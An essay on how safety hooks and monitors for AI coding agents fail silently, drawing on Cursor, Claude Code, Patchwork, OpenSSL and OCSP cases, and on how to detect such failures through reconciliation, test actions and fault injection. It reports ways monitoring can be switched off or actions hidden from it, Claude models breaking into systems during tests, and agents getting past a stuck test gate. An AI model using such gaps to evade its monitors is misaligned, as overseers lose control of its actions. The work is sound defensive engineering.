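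Users can rarely tell whether a check never ran or ran and had its reply lost. In *Cursor-agent CLI never invokes hooks.json on Linux (2026.08.11)*, Jerico_Pingul reported that Cursor's command-line agent ignored all hooks on a Linux machine, although the same version ran them on macOS. Cursor's staff replied that the agent was launching the hooks. Some then exited with code 127, which means that the shell could not find the command, and others with code 0. The user saw that the hooks had no effect and reasonably, but wrongly, inferred that they had never run.

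### Replies the parser could not use

Many guard scripts quote the command in their denial to show the agent and the user what was blocked. One Cursor user had a hook that did this when blocking `git push`, the command that publishes code. According to the user's 2026 report, *beforeShellExecution hook*, the script pasted the command into a JSON template without *escaping* it, that is, without marking quotation marks and line breaks as ordinary text. A plain `git push` produced valid JSON, and Cursor blocked it. When a longer command contained quotation marks and line breaks, the JSON was invalid, so Cursor could not parse the denial and ran the command without warning the user.

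Cursor's staff confirmed the fault. They said failing open was the wrong default for security hooks and passed the report to their team, but gave no date for a change. For now, they recommended the user's workaround of building the reply with a program that escapes the text automatically. The report does not include how long pushes had been getting through.

Whether a denial was readable depended on the command being denied. The monitor in the earlier illustration failed more often on harmful actions than on harmless ones. This hook could fail only when denying a command, because its reply to a permitted command was a fixed text that always parsed. A log of permitted commands would therefore have shown no failures. Claude Code also continues by default after invalid JSON, but its error notice includes the parser's message, so the user has a chance to notice the failure.

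A reply can also be valid JSON but lack the field the parser looks for. Patchwork, a project that adds a policy engine and an audit trail to coding agents, had this problem from February 2026 until 16 April. Its hook was supposed to stop Claude Code from reading password files and SSH keys, running destructive commands and overwriting shared code. Patchwork's *Security Advisory* (2026) explains that the hook expressed a denial as `"allow": false`, whereas Claude Code expects a field called `permissionDecision` with the value "deny". Claude Code ignores fields it does not recognise, so it found no decision in the reply and continued with the action.

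This affected every denial the hook had issued before a tool call since its introduction. It also disabled Patchwork's protection against its own crashes, because the denial the hook was designed to send after an internal error used the same unrecognised format. The audit trail recorded each denial correctly, so anyone who read only those entries would have concluded that the policies were working.

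Patchwork found the fault in a routine review of that trail. One tool call had two entries, "denied" at 19:55:42 and "completed" at 19:55:43, and a denied call should never complete. Two weeks earlier, the developers had corrected a different mistake in the same hook's configuration format without noticing this one. They had tested the policy engine and the hook's output, but not whether Claude Code stopped when the hook denied a call. After the fix, they attempted six kinds of forbidden action, and Claude Code blocked all six. They also told users to investigate past "denied" entries, because those actions had probably run.

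Cursor may have made its parser stricter since the report about `git push`. In *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, a user writes that from about version 3.4.17, built in May 2026, Cursor treats the reply `null` as invalid and blocks the action. Earlier versions let the action run, and the user wanted that behaviour back. The report does not establish what Cursor now does with broken JSON. It does show that strict parsing can treat an abstention as a failure, because some hook authors had used `null` to mean "no objection".

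### Errors the caller ignored

In the remaining cases the failure reached the caller in recognisable form, and the caller continued anyway.

The largest number in this collection comes from issue 81458 on Claude Code's public tracker. This account is second-hand, from *Claude Code Hook Exit 127?*, a guide by Mercer, a pen name for the developer-tools team at Aident, which sells connections between agents and other services. Eleven hooks were supposed to run before tool calls, though Mercer does not describe what each one checked. The path to the project's folder contained a space, and the configuration did not put it in quotation marks, so the shell cut the path at the space and looked for a program that did not exist.

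In a single session, the eleven hooks missed a total of 6,865 invocations. The session recorded code 127 each time, and the tool calls proceeded. If each hook runs at most once per call, at least one hook must have missed 625 or more, so at least 625 tool calls went ahead without a check they should have had.

According to Mercer, a hook that cannot start can still appear as configured in Claude Code, and its script can exist, have the right permissions and work when the user runs it by hand. Anthropic's documentation confirms that this failure does not stop the action by default, but it does not confirm the count.

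Two changes would have prevented this outcome. Listing the program and its arguments separately in the configuration keeps the shell from splitting the path. Setting `onFailure` to "block" stops the action if the hook still doesn't start. In November 2026, Anthropic extended that setting to callback hooks in its Agent SDK.

Claude Code has also dropped hooks before trying to run them. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records that, until version 2.1.101 in April, one unrecognised event name in a settings file made Claude Code ignore the entire file. A user who misspelled the event name for a logging hook could therefore have disabled a guard in the same file. The entry does not give the number of users affected. Since that version, Claude Code still applies the rest of the file.

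A narrower version of the problem remains for *skills*, packaged instructions that can include their own hooks. Since version 2.1.304, the skills from one source can register at most 1,024 hooks in a session, a limit few users will come near. A skill that exceeds it runs without any of its hooks, and the user has to search the debug log to find out.

The best-known precedent is CVE-2008-5077, a fault in OpenSSL, another library for encrypted connections. OpenSSL has a function that verifies a digital signature and returns one of three numbers:

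| Return value | Meaning | How the faulty code treated it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The signature is valid | Valid |
| 0 | The signature is not valid | Not valid |
| −1 | An error prevented verification | Valid |

The function's format was sound, since it kept failure separate from both verdicts. But several parts of OpenSSL tested only whether the result was zero, and C treats any other number as true, so they accepted an error as a valid signature. An attacker impersonating a website could pass the check by sending a malformed signature that caused the error. The fault affected connections to sites with DSA or ECDSA keys, but not to sites with the more common RSA keys.

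Google's security team reported the flaw, and OpenSSL corrected its calling code in version 0.9.8j in January 2009. Every earlier release was vulnerable. The correction did not protect other programs that called the library and had made the same mistake. When callers confuse the states, each one has to be fixed separately, as the NTP time service and the BIND name server were.

The same error can occur in a test harness. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper about limiting what agent software spends, reports an audit that found a release test that stored the exit code of the program under test but never looked at it. The test then checked that everything in one section of the program's output was on a list of expected items. A program that crashed printed nothing, so the test found no unexpected items and passed. The researchers confirmed that the repaired test fails on a deliberately broken program.

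The same audit found that one pipeline's type checker, which looks for mismatched kinds of data in the code, had never run. The pipeline ran its tests first, and their failure ended the job, so existing errors had gone unreported.

### When browsers ignore a missing answer on purpose

Browsers have long accepted a website's certificate when they cannot find out whether it is still valid. A certificate authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, for example after someone steals the site's private key. For years, browsers checked for revocation by asking the authority's server through a protocol called OCSP while connecting to the site. If the server did not answer, most browsers connected anyway, without a warning.

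Unlike the OpenSSL fault, this was a deliberate choice, made for good reasons. OCSP servers were sometimes slow or down, and a browser that required a response would have blocked every site that used the affected certificate authority. Hotel and airport Wi-Fi also often blocks all other traffic until the guest logs in, so the browser may be unable to check the login page's own certificate.

The check tends to fail during an attack, when it is needed. To use a stolen certificate against someone, an attacker normally has to control the connection between the victim and the real site, and can then usually block the OCSP request as well. Adam Langley of Google compared such checks in 2012 to a seat belt that breaks in a crash. The security researcher Moxie Marlinspike had shown in 2009 that, instead of blocking the request, anyone on the connection can forge OCSP's "try again later" error reply,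 because the authority does not sign it.

Browser makers have largely stopped checking for revoked certificates at connection time. Chrome turned these checks off by default in 2012 and instead downloads a list of important revocations in advance. Firefox introduced a compressed record of revoked certificates for desktop users in 2025, and the certificate authority Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP servers the same year. A browser that already has the list doesn't need an answer from a server when it connects. An attacker can try to block updates to the list, but would have to do so continuously, starting well before the victim visits the site.

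An agent's path rule can work this way, but a language-model monitor usually cannot, because it has to judge a command the agent has just written.

### Two remedies compared

Which remedy can help depends on where abstention and failure become indistinguishable. The simpler of two general remedies is to block the action whenever the caller learns that a check has failed. The stricter one is to block it unless the check returns an explicit "allow". The table applies both to the main cases, treating RTK's hook as if it were a guard.

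| Case | States merged in | What the caller received | Would blocking on a failure have helped? | Would requiring "allow" have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTK's missing program | Check | Code 0, no output | No | Yes |
| Cursor's byte-order mark | Check | "allow" | No | No |
| GnuTLS | Check | A negative number | No | Yes, if only 1 counts as "allow" |
| Cursor's fast hooks | Transport | Code 0, output partial or missing | Only if the partial output was unreadable | Yes |
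| Cursor's unescaped command | Parser | Invalid JSON | Yes | Yes |
| Patchwork | Parser | Valid JSON without a known decision | No | Yes |
| Issue 81458 | Caller | Code 127 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenSSL | Caller | −1 | Yes | Yes |
| Revocation checks | Caller | No answer, or an unsigned error | Yes, but sites become unreachable in an outage | The same |

Blocking on a failure helps only when the caller can recognise the failure, so a setting such as `onFailure` doesn't protect against a script that exits with 0 after an error. Requiring an explicit "allow" catches far more failures, because almost every failure in the table produced silence, an unreadable reply or an unexpected number. The exception is the script that returned "allow" from its error handler, which only its author could have prevented.

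The drawback of the stricter remedy is that a check that does not apply has to report this in a form the caller recognises, as the user whose hook returned `null` discovered. The shop's combining rule limits this drawback because it requires an "allow" only from the permission policy.

*On Claude Code 2.1.319, one hook's defer erased another hook's ask* (rulestack, 2026) reports a case in which two hooks responded to the same shell command. One asked for the user's confirmation and the other deferred. Version 2.1.319 dropped the request and ran the command, whereas version 2.1.322 shows the prompt. Neither hook had failed, so no setting for handling hook failures would have applied. The fault was in how Claude Code combined the two replies.

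### Failures that stop the work

A failed check can also be misread as an objection. *IACDM* (2026), which proposes a method for developing software with AI, tested a gate that let an agent proceed only after a hook had recorded passing tests. In 4 of 12 projects, the hook did not register the test results. The gate could not distinguish "not observed" from "observed and failed", so it blocked the agents.

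All four agents got past the gate by feeding it the output of a real test run, and they disclosed this without being asked. None falsified a result, but the gate would have accepted a falsified one because it took any input in the right format and kept no record of where it came from. The researchers found two faults in how the hook's software interpreted test output, but could not determine why the hook had not run in some cases.

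The written record did not show the failure. Before each stage ended, the agent had to document that the project met the criteria for moving on. The 390 entries collected averaged 791 characters. In the four affected projects, the entry about tests correctly stated that they had passed but did not mention that the gate had malfunctioned. Someone reading only these entries would have concluded that the gate had worked in all 12 projects.

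Claude Code's auto mode had a milder version of this problem. When its reviewer gives no verdict, the action does not run, but the person or program that started the agent might not find out. Anthropic says a missing verdict on a subagent's tool call left no trace in the main view until 3 November 2026, when it added a notice. According to oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.337* (2026), an unofficial summary of the 4 December release, a run without a user present now ends with code 1 and an error flag if auto mode could not check an action, though users can restore the old behaviour. A script that starts an agent overnight can therefore detect that some work may be missing.

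### What the reported cases leave out

In each of these cases, somebody noticed the failure. Patchwork's developers happened to compare two log entries, an auditor read GnuTLS's code, and RTK's user saw that a history had stopped growing. A guard that fails in the same way goes unreported if nobody looks, so these cases can't be used to estimate how common such failures are, or even in which of the four places they occur most often.

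The collection probably undercounts failures inside the check. A script that catches its own error and returns "allow" leaves the same record as a working check, whereas a caller that ignores code 127 at least leaves the code in a log, where a later search can find it. Faults that block the agent are the easiest to discover because they interrupt someone's work, as the complaint about `null` shows.

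Products with public trackers and forums are also over-represented. Cursor appears five times here because its users post detailed reports and its staff answer some of them, so the count is not evidence that its hooks are less reliable than those of a company that handles complaints privately. The reports also don't measure harm. They show that forbidden actions could run, and in Patchwork's case that at least one did, but none of the reports on agents describes any resulting damage. If an agent deleted a user's files while a guard was down, the user might blame the agent and never examine the guard.

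## Noticing that a check has stopped working

On most days the shop's path rule denies nothing, because the agent rarely touches the production directory. If the shop logs only denials, the log will be empty whether the rule checked every command and found no match or never ran at all.

A long period without a denial is some evidence of a fault, but this evidence accumulates slowly. If a working rule denies one command a week on average, and the denials are independent of each other, about 87% of days pass without one. The chance that a working rule would deny nothing falls to 5% only after three weeks. For a rule that denies one command a year on average, that takes three years.

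Anthropic disclosed a gap of this kind in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, classifiers meant to stop the company's models from helping people build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. A blog post, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. These classifiers filter chats, not agents' actions, but the problem is the same because the number of blocked contractor chats would have been zero whether the filters were off or no contractor had asked about weapons.

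### Recording and counting evaluations

The first remedy is to record every evaluation, whatever its outcome. The shop's log then contains thousands of completed evaluations and no denials on a quiet day, but thousands of records with the status "failed" during an outage. This remedy misses actions that never reach the enforcement point, because they leave no record. It also misses the script that catches its own error and returns "allow", because that leaves a normal record.

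To find the missing records, the shop needs a count of actions from a source that does not depend on the enforcement point. The agent's transcripts are one, since they contain every tool call that the model wrote. *Reconciliation* means comparing that count with the number of evaluations. A day's figures for the monitor might be:

| | Tool calls |
|---|---|
| In the transcripts, and in need of the monitor | 10,000 |
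| With a completed evaluation | 9,840 |
| With a record marked "failed" | 100 |
| With no record | 60 |

The enforcement point's own records would show 100 failures in 9,940 evaluations, or 1.0%. The true failure rate is 1.6%, because another 60 calls have no record, and an evaluation that never started is also a failure. Those 60 calls deserve attention first, since no retry or failure setting could have applied to them.

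The shop should match each call to its record by identifier, because totals can agree by accident. If a retry creates two records for one call, the extra record will offset a missing record for another call. The shop should also compare the records with the database's own log of what ran. If the log shows a deletion that was recorded as "deny", the shop has the same fault that Patchwork's developers found by chance.

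Reconciliation can't reveal a missed item if the list of what should have been checked also omits it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates this problem. After Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, Anthropic used an AI-driven search to scan about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed another set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff identified them only in August, while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and developers' safeguards, and they included a fourth incident. A reconciliation that took the 141,000 as its total would not have detected the omission.

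Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, filtered them for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents is useful evidence that the search worked, but four are too few to estimate how many it would miss.

When a monitor examines only a sample of actions, the number of completed reviews should be close to the number planned. If it should review a random 25% of a day's 10,000 actions, the expected number is 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 43. A count of 2,000 would be far too low to be chance.

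A check can evaluate every action and still be useless, and comparing the number of evaluations with the number of actions won't reveal the problem. The rule with the misspelled path would complete one evaluation per command, so the counts would match, but every result would be "not applicable".

### Signs of life and test actions

A *liveness signal*, or heartbeat, is a message that a program sends at fixed intervals while it is running. A second program raises an alarm when the messages stop. The second program should run on a different machine, because a machine crash would otherwise stop both the check and the alarm.

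Heartbeats reveal a crashed server within minutes, even at night when no agent is working. They don't detect a server that is running but can't perform its check, for instance because its key for the model provider has expired. They also work poorly for checks such as Claude Code's command hooks, which start afresh for each tool call, so no process exists between calls to send a heartbeat.

The time since the last completed evaluation is a better signal, because it covers every step from the request to a readable answer. On a busy afternoon, ten minutes without a completed evaluation is a clear warning. At three in the morning, it may only mean that the agents are idle, so the shop has to send the check a test request.

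A *test action* is a harmless action that a particular check must deny. To test the monitor, the shop could keep an empty table called `keep_me` in the production database. Every hour, a script submits a short transcript in which the developer forbids the agent to delete that table, followed by a command that deletes it. The permission policy allows table deletion and the path rule finds no file name, so only the monitor can deny the command. If the monitor is down and the enforcement point fails open, the shop loses only an empty table and learns that the monitor isn't working.

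The test has to use the same route as real commands. If the enforcement point fails closed, a timeout also stops the command, so the script must check that an evaluation completed with the finding "deny", not just that the command did not run. It must then confirm that the table still exists, because Patchwork's hook logged denials that Claude Code never applied. Each test also needs a command that the check should allow, because a hook with a Bash syntax error blocks everything and would pass any test that consists only of forbidden commands.

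A language-model monitor can fail a test even when it is working normally. If it wrongly approves the test command 5% of the time, an hourly test produces a false alarm about once a day. Raising the alarm only after two failed tests in a row reduces this to about once in 17 days, if the errors are independent, but delays the discovery of a real fault by an hour. Errors on repeated tests with an identical transcript are probably not independent, which is a reason to vary the wording.

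A test action covers only the route and content it uses. Anthropic documents that when a plugin supplies a tool server, its tools get longer names that include the plugin's name, and a matcher written for the server's short name never fires for them. The check could therefore catch a test deletion through the shell every hour but miss the same deletion through a plugin's database tool. The shop needs one test for each tool that can do serious damage. Even then, a short, harmless test transcript will not reveal that the provider's filter refuses long transcripts about security work.

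### Breaking the check before release

The remaining remedy is *fault injection*, in which the developer breaks each check on purpose before relying on it and observes what happens. Most of the faults worth trying come from cases described earlier:

| Fault to introduce | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Rename the check's program, or put a space in its path | The record shows "failed" and somebody gets an alert |
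| Replace the provider's key with an expired one | The record shows "failed" and that a retry will not help |
| Delay the answer beyond the time limit | The record shows "failed" with the cause "timeout" |
| Return an empty answer, half a JSON object or an unknown field | The record shows "failed" with the cause "unreadable" |
| Remove half of the developer's messages from the transcript | The record shows "failed" with the cause "missing_input" |
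| Forbid a command that contains quotation marks and line breaks | The record shows "deny" and the command does not run |
| Submit 50 forbidden commands at once | There are 50 "deny" records and none of the commands runs |

In each of the first five rows, the enforcement point should also retry, ask or hold the action, whichever the shop has chosen. An hour of such tests would probably have exposed the configuration in issue 81458, where eleven hooks missed 6,865 invocations.

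Fault injection covers only the faults that someone thought of, in the version they tested. Model evaluations have a similar limit. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. A developer can likewise add every fault found in production to the list of faults to inject.

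Outsiders may find faults that the developer has missed. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a pilot exercise in which METR looked for ways around OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. METR found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, and a way agents could have hidden hundreds of their latest actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability in its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

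When a monitor is disabled through a setting rather than by a crash, everything still works as configured. The monitoring service would keep sending heartbeats because it is still reviewing the older agents. Matching each agent's actions to its evaluations would reveal the gap, as long as the list of agents comes from somewhere other than the monitoring service.

### How long a failure stays hidden

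Regular tests limit how long a dead check goes unnoticed. Reliability engineers use a simple formula for equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, which can also fail without anyone noticing until they are needed. Let λ be the rate of silent failures per hour and *T* the number of hours between tests. A failure is about equally likely at any moment between two tests, so it lasts *T*/2 on average before the next test finds it. The average share of time without protection is therefore about

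λ × *T*/2.

With one silent failure per 1,000 hours, λ is 0.001:

| Interval between tests | Calculation | Unprotected share of time |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.001 × 168/2 | About 8% |
| One day | 0.001 × 24/2 | 1.2% |
| One hour | 0.001 × 1/2 | 0.05% |

If the shop's agents propose 1,000 actions an hour and the monitor is tested hourly, a failure lets about 500 actions through unchecked on average. If 0.1% of actions are harmful, that is about one harmful action for every two failures. With daily tests and agents working around the clock, it is about twelve for each failure.

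The formula assumes that failures occur at a constant rate, that λ × *T* is well below 1, that every test finds every failure, and that protection resumes as soon as a test fails. It also uses unprotected time to measure unprotected actions, which assumes that failures don't coincide with dangerous or busy periods. The assumption about λ × *T* matters little here, since the exact calculation for weekly tests gives 7.9% instead of 8.4%, but the others can change the answer a great deal.

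If hourly tests detect only 90% of failures, and the shop finds the rest in a manual review every 720 hours, the failures the tests miss are enough to leave the check not working for 0.0001 × 720/2, or 3.6%, of the time, about 70 times the figure in the table. Using a wider range of test actions would reduce that time, but testing every minute would hardly change it.

Repairs can also leave the agents unprotected for longer than the interval between tests does. An eight-hour repair adds 0.8% of unprotected time if the agents carry on without the check. The shop can avoid that by holding risky actions as soon as a test fails. OpenAI similarly halts the process that caused an alert if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The 30 minutes start only when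 there is an alert, and a monitor that has stopped working raises none, so a failed test or a missing heartbeat should count as an alert too.

Software rarely fails at a constant rate. Many failures begin with a change, such as an update, a new plugin or a moved folder. The hooks in issue 81458 may never have worked in that folder. Testing after every change will therefore find many faults sooner than testing on a fixed schedule, and it is usually easy to automate. An attacker who knows the schedule can also disable a check just after one test and restore it before the next. Testing at random times makes this harder.

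### When several checks fail together

A second monitor seems to solve much of this. If each monitor is down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down at the same time 0.01% of the time, or about four minutes in a 30-day month.

If a tenth of each monitor's failures come from a shared cause, that cause takes both down 0.1% of the time. Their remaining failures, 0.9% for each, overlap by chance only 0.008% of the time. Both monitors are therefore down at once about 0.11% of the time, or 47 minutes a month, almost entirely because of the shared cause. A third monitor with the same weakness would leave the figure at about 0.1%, whereas three independent monitors would all be down only 0.0001% of the time.

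A shared model provider is the most obvious reason for language-model monitors to fail together, since one outage or expired account stops every monitor that runs there. Using two providers removes that cause but leaves others. If the same software assembles the transcript for both monitors and drops the developer's instruction not to touch `orders_old`, neither monitor sees it. If both read their settings from the same file, one mistake in it can disable both. Two models can also refuse the same content.

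The shop can estimate the shared portion from its records by counting the minutes in which both monitors failed and comparing that count with the four expected by chance. One bad month is weak evidence, because a single long outage can account for the whole difference. The count also leaves out faults that neither monitor reports, such as the missing instruction. Fault injection helps here, because the developer can cut off each provider, network connection and settings file in turn and list the checks that stop each time.

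One check can back up another only for actions that both would deny. The path rule runs on the agent's own machine and doesn't depend on the monitor's provider, but it can't replace the monitor for a command that names no file, so it offers no protection against the deletion of `orders_old`.

### What to report about a monitor

A single figure for a monitor, such as "95% accurate", combines or omits several things that an operator needs to know. Three measures separate them:

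- the *failure rate*, among all actions that the monitor should have checked
- the *abstention rate*, among completed evaluations
- the *accuracy* on completed evaluations, which requires actions whose correct answer somebody knows

The operator should report each of them by type of action. Here is how a day's figures for the shop's monitor could look:

| Type of action | Should be checked | Failed | Failure rate | Undecided | Abstention rate |
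|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% | 90 of 8,955 | 1% |
| Other shell commands | 900 | 27 | 3% | 44 of 873 | 5% |
| Table deletions | 100 | 20 | 20% | 16 of 80 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 92 | 0.9% | 150 of 9,908 | 1.5% |

The last row looks good only because file edits make up 90% of the work. Of the 100 table deletions, the monitor fails on 20, is undecided on 16, and gives a verdict on only 64. If the enforcement point fails open, the overall detection rate for harmful deletions would be far below the monitor's accuracy.

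Because harm is rare, the operator should measure accuracy with two numbers, the share of harmful actions that the monitor denies and the share of harmless ones that it denies by mistake. The operator usually has to plant the harmful examples and should also report how many of them produced no result. It should count "not applicable" and "undecided" results separately, because a rise in "not applicable" suggests that the agents' actions have changed or a rule is broken, while a rise in "undecided" suggests harder cases.

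Failure rates estimated from small counts need a margin of error. With 20 failures in 100 deletions, the true failure rate could plausibly be between 13% and 29%. Even if the monitor had not failed in 300 deletions, its true failure rate could still be 1%, because one with that rate has about a 5% chance of going 300 deletions without failing.

### What developers and reviewers disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI have published descriptions of *offline* monitoring, in which a model reviews transcripts of internal agents after they have acted. When an evaluation fails in such a system, the transcript goes unread, but no action is blocked or permitted as a result.

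*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies report what fraction of their models' outputs they monitor in each type of deployment. It also recommends reporting how many synthetic attacks (transcripts written to contain harmful actions) reach a human reviewer, how many the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. GovAI thinks companies currently report too little for outsiders to judge how well the monitoring works.

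GovAI's list captures evaluation failures indirectly, because a crashed monitor would lower the share of synthetic attacks that reach a reviewer. But the list doesn't separate these failures from attacks that the monitor read and missed. A developer would repair software to fix evaluation failures and improve the model or its prompt to fix missed attacks, so the evaluation failure rate is still worth publishing separately.

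Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes a language model that supervised its employees' use of Claude Code. For more than 90% of employees, the supervisor ran on at least 10% of code edits and shell commands. It also read the earlier actions in the session, so it covered more than 10% of all actions. It flagged about 10,000 cases a week. A second model removed common false positives and summarised the rest, and a researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

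Anthropic tested the supervisor on four sets of planted or edited attacks. It caught 91% of 187 subtle attacks, all of 37 simple ones, 98% of 46 others, and all five real transcripts that staff had altered by hand. The test did not include the model that filters out false positives. GovAI also objects that a later filter can discard a transcript that the first monitor correctly flagged.

Anthropic's August report appears to confirm the concern. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary that quotes the report at length, the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but in two cases discarded most of the true positives. In the quoted passages, one monitor reads 25% of the prompts and answers in which a tool call from the most common coding agents might have an important effect. For other internal traffic with signs of tool use, the additional sample is 0.2%.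 Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring could be disabled in some simple ways. A METR staff member who looked for weaknesses found several new ones, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

The same report describes unmonitored agents that had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a partial remedy. The company has expanded offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models, and is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls are meant to prevent a problem that reconciliation can only detect afterwards.

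Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight, so they assessed Anthropic's written evidence and did not test whether the monitors were running. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

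METR's pilot exercise produced an outside estimate of how much of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. Claims Journal reports the estimate as about 75% to 94%, for models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. The monitor could have read at most that share. If 2% of the eligible evaluations had failed, the monitor would have evaluated only 74% to 92% of the traffic, and the published estimate would be the same. According to GovAI, OpenAI also reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since employees may notice only blatant cases, but it shows that the monitor was running on those transcripts.

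The published sampling rates and the estimate of eligible traffic describe what a monitor was supposed to read, and the detection figures describe how it performed on test transcripts. None of these is a failure rate. Either company could calculate one by dividing the number of selected transcripts that produced no readable result by the total number selected for monitoring.
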